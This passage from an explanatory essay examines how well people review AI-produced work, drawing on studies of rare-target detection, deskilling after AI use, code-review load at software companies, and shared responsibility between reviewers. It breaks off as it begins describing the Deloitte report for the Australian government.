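*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared people's responses when targets were rare (1% to 30% of displays) and when they appeared about half the time. Rarity made people much less ready to report a target, by 1.80 standard deviations (95% interval 1.46 to 2.14). It had no reliable effect on their sensitivity, meaning how well they could tell displays with a target from those without one. The average may be somewhat inflated, since smaller studies tended to report larger effects,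 which can happen when journals favour striking results.

Some of this shift makes sense. In signal detection theory, a person who wants to minimise the total cost of mistakes should refuse a command when

P(evidence | dangerous) ÷ P(evidence | safe) > [(1 − p) ÷ p] × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

A person should refuse a command when the visible evidence is sufficiently more typical of dangerous commands than of safe ones. If wrongly approving and wrongly refusing are equally bad, the threshold for this ratio is 1 when half of all commands are dangerous and 99 when 1% are, so refusing requires much stronger evidence when danger is rare. But if approving a dangerous command is 1,000 times as bad as refusing a safe one, the threshold at 1% falls to about 0.1, and she should refuse even some commands that look more like safe ones. Users who respond only to rarity will therefore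 approve too much when the rare mistake is a disaster.

People also have to estimate p from the prompts they have seen. Under one standard rule, which assumes no prior knowledge of the rate, the estimated chance that the next prompt is dangerous is 1 ÷ (n + 2) after n safe ones. The estimate is about 8% after ten safe prompts and about 2% after 50. A tester could therefore grow less watchful during a session because each safe prompt lowers the estimate, without being tired or bored. This may look the same as habituation, in which attention to a repeated signal fades. A break can reverse habituation, but it wouldn't change the tester's estimate, because it provides no new evidence about how common dangerous commands are.

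*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes three reasons people doing visual searches may miss targets they expect to be rare: they stop looking sooner, they need more evidence before they call something a target, and their eyes are drawn less to things that resemble one. Similarly, a developer facing a permission prompt might read only the first word of a command, read all of it but assume an unfamiliar web address is fine, or not think to look for an address at all.

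To test whether expectations matter, Becker and colleagues had 102 students look for a letter T among similar shapes. Ten percent of the ordinary displays contained one. In one version, they mixed in extra displays with known targets and told students afterwards whether a T had been there. Students then found more of the targets in the ordinary displays, with almost no extra false alarms, and took about a quarter of a second longer to decide that no T was there. In later experiments, the benefit depended on how closely the extra targets matched the real ones. By analogy, a developer who has recently seen several dangerous deletions may get better at noticing deletions but not at noticing data leaks.

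Part of the effect may also come from pressing keys out of habit. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) found that people missed far fewer rare targets when they could correct their last response. This suggests that they sometimes saw the target just after pressing the wrong key. Later experiments with realistic luggage images still found the effect when people could correct themselves, so habit isn't the whole explanation. But a developer who allows a deletion out of habit and notices the mistake a moment later may not be able to undo it.

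It is uncertain how far any of this applies to permission prompts. A knife in a bag has a recognisable shape, whereas the danger of a command may depend on what the user asked for and where the files are. Feedback matters too, since Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every display whether they had been right. They also describe classification tasks without feedback in which people did the opposite, counting more borderline items as targets when real ones became rare. A developer gets ambiguous feedback. Work usually continues without trouble after she approves a command, which seems to confirm that it was safe, but she may not discover a leaked password for months.

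### Better AI, less careful review

Rare errors can be hard to catch and still do less harm than common ones. The share of outputs that remain faulty after review is

r = e × (1 − d)

where e is the share that were faulty before review and d is the detection rate. The formula assumes that the reviewer fixes every fault she catches and doesn't add new ones.

| Faulty before review (e) | Caught by the reviewer (d) | Faulty after review (r) |
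|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 5% |
| 6% | 50% | 3% |
| 6% | 17% | 5% |
| 1% | 0% | 1% |

If an AI's error rate falls from 10% to 6% and its users keep catching half of the errors, the rate of uncaught errors falls from 5% to 3%. If they relax and catch only 17%, the rate stays at about 5% (6% × 0.83 = 4.98%), so the finished work is no more reliable even though the AI has improved. The users may still benefit from spending less time on review, but they could easily believe that the work has become more reliable too.

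Less checking isn't always a problem, as the last row shows. An AI that is wrong 1% of the time leaves fewer errors with no review than the first AI did with a fairly careful reviewer. The luggage experiment follows the same pattern. When tools appeared in half of the displays, people missed 7% of them, which meant overlooking a tool in 3.5% of all displays. When tools were 50 times rarer, appearing in 1% of displays, people missed 30% of them but overlooked a tool in only 0.3% of all displays, about one-twelfth the earlier rate.

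The formula gives the share of outputs that are still faulty after review, but the number of faulty outputs also depends on how much work people produce. If 10% of outputs have errors and reviewers catch half of them, 100 outputs contain five faulty ones after review. If a better AI with a 6% error rate lets a team produce 300 outputs, and the team catches 17% of the errors, about 15 faulty ones get through. The formula also counts all errors equally, and the errors that a better AI still makes may be more serious or harder to spot.

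### From approving steps to interrupting

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, gives a longer view of how people supervise Claude Code. It compares users by how many sessions they have had. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of their sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Over a similar range of experience, interruptions became more frequent. Users with around ten sessions stopped the agent in 5% of turns, and more experienced users did so in about 9%. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

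On one reading, users gradually stop reviewing. They click through prompts for a while, find that nothing bad happens and turn the prompts off. The survey answers about becoming less careful and the habit of writing broad rules both fit this reading well. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* notes that even experienced users let more than 90% of steps run without intervening.

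Anthropic interprets the data as a change of strategy. A new user who approves each action has little need to interrupt, because she can stop the agent at the next prompt. An experienced user lets it work and steps in when something goes wrong. Interruptions nearly doubled with experience, but they should have fallen if users had stopped paying attention altogether. People can also check finished work without interrupting. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 73.9% of respondents said they manually review the agent's changes.

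The rise in interruptions is evidence of attention, but it doesn't show that users step in more often overall. Suppose a new user gets five prompts per turn and refuses 3% of them. She refuses at least one prompt in 14% of turns, on top of any interruptions. When she switches to automatic approval, those refusals disappear. Even if her interruptions rise from 5% to 9% of turns, she could still be stopping the agent less often overall.

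Many interruptions also have little to do with catching mistakes. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions classified by Claude, 32% provided missing technical context or corrections, 17% happened because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much, and 7% happened because the user already had enough help to continue alone. If the mix is the same for both groups, interruptions that provide context or corrections rise from about 1.6% of turns for new users to 2.9% for experienced users.

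The comparison between new and experienced users included only people who had signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by publication averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been comfortable with automatic approval from the start. Anthropic also suggests that some people may have needed time to find the setting they preferred, since manual approval was the default, and that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

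Users may also have had good reason to supervise less. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the most challenging tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. In the formula, e may have fallen enough to offset a lower d. But Claude judged which tasks were successful, and it could have missed some of the same faults as the users.

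To choose between the two readings, researchers would need to plant the same faults in sessions with manual and automatic approval and count how many of them users caught before the work took effect. Both readings could be partly right. A user who watches an agent work can see it edit the wrong file or get stuck in a loop, and can stop it. She is much less likely to interrupt over a test it didn't run or a cost it left out. Anthropic also cautions that software is unusually easy to supervise this way because people can test it before release. The purchasing manager can't test her memo like that. She can only step in at the right moment if she still knows what a supplier comparison should contain, and knowing that may get harder as the agent does more of the comparisons for her.

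## How heavy use changes the ability to check

Suppose that after a year of using AI to compare quotes, the purchasing manager approves another memo that leaves out freight. She may have stopped opening the quotes, or she may still open them but no longer think to look for freight. A reprimand from the finance director could fix the first problem within a day but not the second, because the manager would read both quotes carefully and still miss the $6,200.

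The formula for finding errors, d = 1 − e^(−αs), has separate terms for effort (s) and skill (α). In the example of reports with $500 errors, $5 of checking finds 60% of them. Halving either the manager's effort or her skill lowers this to about 37%. So a drop in the detection rate, like the one among Anthropic's testers within a session, doesn't by itself show whether people are trying less or have become less skilled.

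Losing skill can also make people try less. In the same example, the first dollar she spends on checking returns about $3.35 at her original skill. If α falls from about 0.18 to 0.05, that dollar returns only 98 cents. She would then do better not to check at all, though an onlooker would see only that she had stopped making an effort.

Researchers could separate the two by planting errors in AI work and testing how well reviewers find them before and after months of heavy use, giving them plenty of time and a good reason to look. The studies below each measured something narrower.

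### Knowledge that comes from doing the work

To reconstruct the reasoning behind a piece of work, a person has to know what it should include. The manager knows that some suppliers charge separately for freight because she has compared quotes herself, perhaps misjudging one. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge argued that people develop this kind of knowledge only by using it and seeing the results, and recall it easily only if they use it often. In her day, former manual operators monitored the automated plants, and she warned that later generations would not have their skills.

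Memory research supports part of this. In a typical experiment, some people read a word pair such as "rapid, fast", while others see "rapid, f" and must think of the second word. People who come up with the word themselves tend to remember it better, which psychologists call the generation effect. *The generation effect* (Bertsch, Pesta and colleagues, 2007) combined 86 studies and found an average advantage of 0.40 standard deviations, so the average person who generates the material remembers it better than about 66% of those who read it.

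That advantage is moderate and concerns memory for specific material. If the manager reads a table instead of building it, she may forget Northfield's unit price sooner, but she can look that up. Knowing that freight belongs in the table is a different kind of knowledge, and experiments with word pairs don't test it.

### Developers learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested something closer to that knowledge. They recruited 52 developers who used the programming language Python at least once a week but had never used Trio, a code library for running several operations at once. The developers had up to 35 minutes to complete two small programming tasks with Trio. A randomly chosen half could ask a GPT-4o chatbot for help, and it could write the full solution to both tasks. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

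According to Anthropic's *AI assistance coding skills*, the group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%. The paper gives the difference as 4.15 points out of 27 (0.74 standard deviations, p = .010), which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17. The AI group wasn't significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes talking to the chatbot.

The quiz measured some of the skills a reviewer needs, but participants didn't have to decide whether to approve AI-written code. Shen and Tamkin tested debugging, code reading and concepts, which they consider important for overseeing AI, and left out questions on writing code. The gap was largest on debugging, meaning finding and diagnosing errors, and smallest on code reading. This breakdown by question type was exploratory, and each type had only a few questions.

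The researchers think the group without AI learned more because they ran into more errors and had to fix them. The median developer hit three errors without AI and one with it. Some were typos, but others came from misunderstanding how Trio works, and the quiz covered the same ideas. This explanation makes sense, though the experiment did not vary the number of errors separately from access to AI.

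Typing out the chatbot's code instead of pasting it didn't seem to help. Nine people in the AI group typed it and another nine pasted it, and their quiz scores were similar. This fits the generation effect, since typing out a solution doesn't require coming up with it.

### Using AI and still learning

From screen recordings, Shen and Tamkin identified six ways that people used the chatbot:

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
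|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or verify their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

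The 12 people in the bottom three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the group without AI, while the 12 in the top three rows averaged about 33%. If the way people used the chatbot caused this difference, AI harmed learning only for those who relied on it instead of thinking for themselves.

But people chose how to use the AI, and those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or may already have understood more about this kind of programming. Shen and Tamkin also sorted the patterns into high-scoring and low-scoring groups after seeing the scores, which guarantees some difference between them. The 86% comes from only two people. To find out whether follow-up questions preserve learning, researchers would have to assign some people to ask them.

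The third row is worrying for anyone who plans to have the AI check its own work. These people repeatedly asked the chatbot for verification, took the longest and scored the lowest. They may have been struggling the most, but a person who relies on the chatbot to find every error also gets little practice at finding errors herself.

The experiment shows people failing to gain a skill, not losing one they already had. It lasted about an hour, and the quiz came straight after the tasks, so we don't know how much either group remembered a month later. Shen and Tamkin told participants to finish as fast as they could and paid them a flat $150. A developer who never expects to use Trio again has little reason to learn it under those conditions. The paper is still good evidence that people can finish a task with AI and know much less about it than they would have otherwise. It doesn't prove that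 AI makes people "slower and dumber", and Goedecke, in *How does AI impact skill formation?*, questions that interpretation, which some readers have drawn from it.

GPT-4o in a chat window also requires more work from the user than current coding agents do. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more, because users don't have to spend time working out what to ask. That seems likely for someone who approves each step without reading it, but Shen and Tamkin didn't test agents.

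### Finding polyps without AI

The developers were learning something new, but *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors who already had the skill. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged about 28 years of experience.

During a colonoscopy, doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 procedures after, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

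This measures the doctors' unaided performance, and nobody tested whether they noticed the AI's mistakes. But unaided performance matters for checking, because when the AI fails to mark a growth, the doctor can catch the omission only by spotting the growth herself.

The AI wasn't necessarily the cause of the decline. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity for patients from their waiting lists. Procedures rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that the heavier workload could have affected the results (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). The patients may also have differed between the periods. The analysis adjusted for age and sex, but the reason for the procedure was unknown in 37% of cases.

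In the second period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of procedures, a lower rate than they had achieved without it in the first. The doctors may have got worse, with AI making up only part of the loss, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. Doctors found about 0.06 advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per procedure in both periods, so any additional growths they missed were probably mostly less serious.

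Even if AI did cause the decline, the doctors may have kept their skill but stopped looking as hard. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated, less focused and less responsible, which are mainly changes in effort. They also argue that other changes over time are unlikely to explain the result, saying that such experienced doctors' skills probably wouldn't change much over a short period. The same argument makes it unlikely that three months with AI erased those skills.

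### Three years in Japan

A longer study found no decline. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) describes 53 doctors who performed 4,712 colonoscopies over three years, some with AI and some without. When working without AI, doctors who had previously found adenomas in at least 25% of procedures continued to improve. Those who had started below 25% did not change significantly.

This could mean that the AI taught the stronger doctors what to look for, although they might have improved with practice anyway. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, cautions that it took place at a single centre and that developers of the AI system were on the research team. It also says that none of the doctors were classed as beginners, for whom keeping skills is crucial. (The editorial describes the Polish decline as greatest among less experienced doctors, but Budzyń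 and colleagues reported no such result, and all their doctors were experienced.)

A steady adenoma detection rate may also hide a decline in doctors' ability to notice dangerous growths. According to *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese study, doctors found significantly more large adenomas and more than twice the rate of invasive cancer in procedures without AI than in procedures with it. The letter suggests that AI may draw doctors' attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones. But it compares procedures with and without AI, so it can't show a lasting loss of ability.

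### Four weeks of judging the news

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) came closer to measuring checking itself. In sessions at weeks 0, 2 and 4, 67 participants judged whether news items, each a headline with an image, were real or made by AI. They first judged four items alone, then judged them again after discussing them with a GPT-4o chatbot that argued for the correct answer. They ended each session by judging new items without the chatbot.

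Participants were about 21 percentage points more accurate with the chatbot than before talking to it. But on the new items at the end of each session, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0. Their accuracy on fakes fell by about 26 points over the month, according to the fitted trend, while their accuracy on real items barely changed. If they had only become more trusting, they should have accepted more of the real items too, so they seem to have become worse at telling real from fake, at least at that point in the session.

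Accuracy at the start of each session is a better test of lasting ability than accuracy at the end, because participants hadn't just been talking to the chatbot. It was 6.8 points lower in week 4 than in week 0, but the difference wasn't significant (95% interval from 15.3 points lower to 1.7 points higher). This result is consistent with a real loss of ability or with none. Rani and colleagues think the sharper drop at the end of sessions came at least partly from short-term dependence or tiredness, and that people recovered between sessions.

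The study also had no group that did the same tasks without AI, so boredom by the third session or harder fakes later on might explain its results. The researchers had only 49 items to draw on, so a few unusually hard ones could have skewed the results. Participants had little reason to keep checking the chatbot's answers, because the researchers had removed the six items it originally got wrong.

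Participants didn't always notice that they weren't improving. Rani and colleagues counted 18 people who started out sceptical and later felt the AI had taught them something. One said it had taught them to compare several credible sources, which is good advice, but the group's scores didn't improve. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, some people in the AI group did notice, and said they had been "lazy" or still had gaps in their understanding.

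The chatbot's approach may matter too. When it asked guiding questions, people tended to be better at spotting fakes after the conversations (a correlation of 0.29) but worse during them (−0.18). This fits the idea that people learn more when they have to produce the answer. But the 0.29 correlation was barely significant (p = .047), and the researchers classified the conversations by 21 strategies and calculated several sets of correlations, so a few would look significant by chance.

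### The MIT essay study

The best-known study of AI and thinking is probably *Your Brain on ChatGPT* by Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) at the MIT Media Lab. Its 54 participants wrote essays with ChatGPT, a search engine or neither, while electrodes on their heads recorded their brain activity (EEG). The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connectivity, a measure of how closely activity in different parts of the brain is linked. They also struggled to quote from essays they had just written.

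The generation effect would predict the trouble with quoting, since many of the sentences weren't the participants' own. We should also expect the EEG difference, because writing an essay unaided is a different task from asking for one. That difference doesn't show that people who ask for an essay have lost the ability to write or judge one.

The claim of a lasting effect depends mostly on a fourth session with only 18 participants. In it, people who had used ChatGPT wrote without it, and people who had written unaided used it. The former ChatGPT users were writing unaided for the first time in the study, while the comparison group had already done so three times, so practice may explain some of the difference. The paper became famous as a preprint, without peer review. The study measured memory, writing and brain activity, but did not test whether participants could find errors in an AI's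 essay.

### Moving on to harder questions

A more optimistic hypothesis, sometimes called the displacement hypothesis, is that people put the effort they save into harder questions. Shen and Tamkin give the example of accounting software, which let accountants spend less time on calculations and more on finding better bookkeeping and tax strategies. The purchasing manager could likewise use the hour she saves on a table to find out whether Harlow delivers on time.

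There is some evidence that people who use AI move their effort elsewhere. The stronger doctors in Japan continued to improve, and the developers who asked only about concepts learned about as much as those without AI. Anthropic has suggested that experienced users of Claude Code attempt harder tasks. But the knowledge workers surveyed by Lee, Sarkar and colleagues said far more often that AI reduced the effort of evaluation than that it increased it, so if they were moving effort elsewhere, most of it apparently wasn't going into evaluation.

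The experiments mostly gave participants little chance to move on to anything harder. Shen and Tamkin's developers had two tasks and were told to hurry, so anyone who saved time finished early. To test the hypothesis, researchers would need to track for weeks or months how people use the time they save, and test both their old skills and any new ones.

Even if the hypothesis is right, people may become less able to check the work they hand over. A manager who leaves freight quotes to an AI and negotiates contracts instead could become much better at negotiating but forget how to compare quotes. That would be fine if the AI's comparisons were as reliable as a calculator's sums, but if they still contain errors that she is supposed to catch, she has lost a skill her job requires.

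### How little long-term evidence there is

Research on lasting effects is limited. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon, 2026) gathered 584 empirical papers, only 21 of them about AI. Those 21 relied heavily on self-reports and included a much smaller proportion of experiments and long-term studies than the research on older technologies. The review covered only negative effects, so it can't show how often researchers found none. Its searches ended in August 2025, so it missed some of the newest work.

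The studies described here followed developers for about an hour, news readers for four weeks, Polish doctors for three months after AI arrived, essay writers for four months and Japanese doctors for three years. The longest study found no decline, but it supports only a limited conclusion because it covered a visual task at one centre. The doctors also continued to do some procedures without AI, and that practice may have preserved their skill. A manager who has an agent make every supplier comparison wouldn't get that practice.

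*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) says that experiments repeatedly find that people perform better with AI, but that their unaided ability afterward is no better or is worse, depending heavily on how they interact with it. The paper doesn't claim that current evidence proves AI is eroding learning at scale. The main problem it raises is that existing measurements are much better at capturing how people use skills they already have than how new workers acquire them.

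That gap matters most for people who start their careers reviewing AI work. The purchasing manager compared quotes for years before she had an AI assistant, so she has knowledge to lose. A trainee who has only approved AI comparisons might never learn that a quote can leave out freight. None of these studies followed such a trainee from the start of the job. A before-and-after test would show no decline, because the trainee would have missed the omission both times.

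## What happens when teams review AI work

A trainee comparing suppliers' quotes may not know that a quote can leave out freight, but this may do no harm if a colleague checks the comparison before the company orders anything. Most organisations rely on a second person's review. A second developer reads a code change before it takes effect, a partner reads a consultant's report, and the finance director signs the purchasing manager's memo. AI makes this harder because it produces more work than the reviewers have time to check. It can also make it unclear who was supposed to follow the reasoning.

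### More changes in the same five hours

Suppose a developer has five hours a week to review her colleagues' code changes. With ten changes a week, she can spend 30 minutes on each. If her colleagues start using AI and submit twenty, she has only 15 minutes for each.

Suppose that 10% of changes contain a fault and that 30 minutes of review finds 60% of the faults. If a developer reviews ten changes a week, they contain one fault on average, and about 0.4 faults a week get through. If the number of changes doubles to twenty and the developer's total review time stays the same, each change gets 15 minutes, which finds about 37% of the faults under the earlier formula for effort and detection. The twenty changes contain two faults on average, and about 1.3 get through, which is about three times as many as before.

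She could instead spend 30 minutes on each of ten changes and approve the others unread. If she picks the ten at random, 1.4 faults a week get through, slightly more than if she splits her time evenly. If she can pick ten that contain 80% of the faults, about 1.0 gets through. Concentrating her time also makes more sense for faults like the missing freight, which a hurried reader rarely notices. If she finds only 10% of those in 15 minutes, splitting her time evenly lets 1.8 a week through.

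### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a mid-sized software company through almost exactly this change. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues can review before someone merges it into the shared code. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers, from January 2024 to April 2026.

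By April 2026, active developers were opening an average of 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the 21.2 of early 2025. These averages cover the 564 developers who were active for at least three months. It is less certain how much of the increase AI caused, because developers chose when to adopt it and how heavily to use it. The researchers' main estimate, which compares developers with colleagues in the same month, is that AI increased pull requests about 1.46 times.

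Reviewers had to handle the whole increase, whatever caused it. The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61. A reviewer whose hours stayed the same would have had less than a third as much time per line as before.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
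|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |

The share of pull requests that people reviewed fell, but the total number of pull requests had tripled. If the earlier shares applied in early 2025, the number with a commented human review rose by about two thirds, while the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The median reviewer wrote about three commented reviews a month throughout, but roughly doubled their silent approvals. It looks as though people did as much close review as before and the extra work didn't get any.

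A reviewer may have read a change closely before approving it without comment, but it's hard to believe that reviewers with twice the load did that twice as often.

The findings on review time are more favourable to the reviewers, who did not scrutinise AI's code less than code colleagues had written themselves. After the mandate, pull requests that the company labelled as AI-authored took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a merge or closure than others of similar size by the same author in the same month. They also drew about 9% more human comments and were no less likely to get a human review.

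However, the time a pull request stays open is an ambiguous measure, because a reviewer may take a day to read it closely or to get through nineteen others first. He and colleagues interpret the delay as a bottleneck. In 2025, the time needed to finish 90% of merged pull requests peaked at about 66 hours, then fell. For pull requests that a human had reviewed with comments, it peaked at about 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026, compared with 63 before the surge. The company got faster by sending fewer changes through careful review, and late in the period it began to route some through AI review and automatic approval.

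### Why a steady revert rate proves little

The company's usual measures of quality changed little. The share of pull requests that were merged fell gradually from 91% to 85%, and the share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. The researchers take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say they can't rule out some loss of quality.

A revert happens only if a fault gets past review, someone notices it, and that person undoes the change instead of repairing it. So

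revert rate = e × (1 − d) × n

where e × (1 − d) is the share still faulty after review, as before, and n is the share of those that someone notices and reverts. These invented cases all give the same revert rate:

| | Faulty before review (e) | Caught in review (d) | Faulty after review | Noticed and reverted (n) | Revert rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good review | 10% | 50% | 5% | 40% | 2% |
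| Better code, weaker review | 6% | 17% | 5% | 40% | 2% |
| Missed faults | 10% | 20% | 8% | 25% | 2% |

In the last row, reviewers miss more faults and their colleagues later notice fewer of them. Both could easily happen at once, because people who haven't read the code are less likely to realise it is doing something wrong.

At the usage levels of April 2026, He and colleagues estimate that AI had multiplied bug fixes per developer by 2.6 and pull requests overall by 1.8. They can't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones that AI had introduced. They also found that developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository (a project's store of code) within seven days of merging an AI-authored change than after merging other changes. But developers were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, and the difference between the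 two increases wasn't significant.

That is mildly reassuring, but the test is crude. Authors opened a fix within seven days about 45% of the time anyway, and the test misses any fault that another developer fixes or that appears three months later.

### How reviewers treat changes written by agents

The company in that study was unusually keen on AI and set no limit on spending for the tools. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests written by AI agents in public projects on GitHub, a site where developers share and review code. Of these, 61.4% had no recorded review, 22.7% were reviewed only by other AI agents, and 15.9% had a person take part in the review.

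Many pull requests by people also get no recorded review. In projects that had both kinds, people took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of those by humans. The low overall figure for agents' pull requests therefore seems to reflect which projects use agents more than how reviewers respond to them.

Reviewers did write different kinds of comments on agents' changes. About 26% of human comments on those changes were instructions to an AI agent, such as telling it to fix a formatting error, compared with under 2% on changes by people. Excluding those instructions and routine commands to other automated tools, people left about 0.43 comments per agent-written change and 0.74 per human-written one. An instruction can still come from careful review, since someone has to notice a fault before asking an agent to fix it. The remaining comments include some as brief as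 "lgtm" ("looks good to me"). Duma and colleagues count a silent approval as no review, and they didn't adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes.

Other studies differ on how much review AI work gets, depending on what they compare. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79.0% of merged changes made by people working with AI had no outside review or comment. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that changes by four of the five agents studied drew more comments on average than changes by people.

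*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations. The median gap in human review rates between AI-assisted and other changes was 8.1 percentage points, but it disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors account for most of it. Human comments per thousand lines fell for every kind of change, including changes made without AI. Reviewers may be paying less attention to everything, though more verbose code would also lower this rate.

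These results fit the idea that people review code less thoroughly when there is more of it, whoever wrote it. They give less support to the idea that people trust AI's code more than a colleague's.

Reviewers say they trust AI-written code less than human-written code. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 people with experience of code review, 77.8% of whom had more pull requests to review since AI-authored ones became common. The survey asked about refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does. If the change passed its automated tests, 52.3% said they were likely to accept it without further explanation when a human had written it, and 19.7% when an AI had. The true gap may be smaller, because the question about AI always came second and was worded slightly differently.

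These stated standards don't contradict the records from He's company. A reviewer can sincerely want an explanation for every AI refactoring and still approve one without comment when a dozen more are waiting.

In *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026) studied projects that adopted GitHub's AI reviewer after its launch in February 2025. Reviews of human contributions became more efficient, but developers and automated accounts submitted more changes, and maintainers ended up with more to review.

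### Comprehension debt

When a team merges code faster than its members can follow it, the effects may not show up for months. In *Comprehension Debt*, Osmani (2026), a software engineer who now works on Claude Code at Anthropic, defines the term as the growing gap between how much code a system contains and how much of it any human understands. The term is based on "technical debt", the extra work that shortcuts in code create later. Osmani argues that teams notice technical debt because builds slow down and people dread touching certain files, but code that nobody understands can be tidy and pass every test.

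The researcher Margaret-Anne Storey describes a student team that, by week seven, could no longer make simple changes without breaking something unexpected. Nobody on the team could explain why they had made particular design decisions or how the parts were meant to fit together.

Osmani's argument is partly about speed. A senior engineer used to be able to review code faster than a junior could write it, and reviewing it taught the senior what was in the system. Now a junior with an AI tool can produce code faster than a senior can examine it. Osmani concludes that organisations can no longer assume that "reviewed code is understood code". More testing helps only up to a point, because people don't write tests for behaviour they haven't thought of. For example, a cost calculation that leaves out freight would pass any test written by someone who also forgot freight.

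Comprehension debt is a plausible idea, but nobody has measured it well. Osmani says the usual performance figures don't capture it, which makes his claim hard to test. Long before AI, large companies ran on code that none of their employees fully understood. In practice, a company mainly needs someone who can work out the relevant part when it breaks, and AI may help with that too. But at the company that He and colleagues studied, the codebase grew from about 4 million to 6.5 million lines while the share of changes with a commented human review nearly halved, so the gap between the code that existed and the code people understood very probably widened.

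### When each person expects the other to check

A team with plenty of time can still let errors through if each person thinks someone else is responsible for finding them. The purchasing manager knows that the finance director has to sign the memo, so she may rely on him to check it. He knows that she had the quotes, so he may assume she compared them.

The checking rule shows why this can be sensible for each of them but bad for the company. In the earlier example, 4% of reports contained a $500 error and a $5 check found 60% of them, so the check was worth $12. Suppose the manager believes that the director will catch 60% of the errors she misses. Her check then helps only when he would have missed the error, so it is worth 40% of $12, or $4.80. That is less than the $5 it costs, so she should skip it. If he reasons the same way about her, neither checks, and errors cost the company an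 average of $20 per report. If one of them had checked, the average cost would have been about $13, including the $5 check.

Reviewers have even less reason to check when the loss falls on other people. If the manager's department would bear only a tenth of the $500 loss, her check is worth $1.20 to her even if nobody else reviews the work.

Adding a second reviewer can make detection worse if both reviewers relax. Two people who each catch 60% of errors independently catch 84% between them. If each catches only 30%, together they catch 51%, which is less than one careful person would catch alone. They need to catch about 37% each to match that person. These figures are optimistic because they assume that the reviewers miss errors independently. Two people who read the same polished memo without reading the quotes, for example, will both miss the freight.

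The same could happen when the other reviewer is an AI. A developer who sees that an automated reviewer has already passed a change might reasonably look at it less closely. By April 2026, that would have applied to most changes at He's company.

Some reviewers try to establish who is responsible for an AI-authored change before they review it. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 41.8% said they first look for evidence that a known person will maintain the change. One respondent wrote that they review the submitter's work and not the model's output, so the submitter needs to stand behind it.

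### The Deloitte report

The best-known example of AI errors getting past two organisations is a report that the consulting firm Deloitte wrote for the Australian government. In December 2024, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte for a seven-month review of the Targeted Compliance Framework, an IT system that automates welfare penalties, according to *Deloitte to Refund Australian Government Over AI Errors* (Sharma, 2025). The contract was worth about A$440,000, and the department published the report on its website in July 2025.

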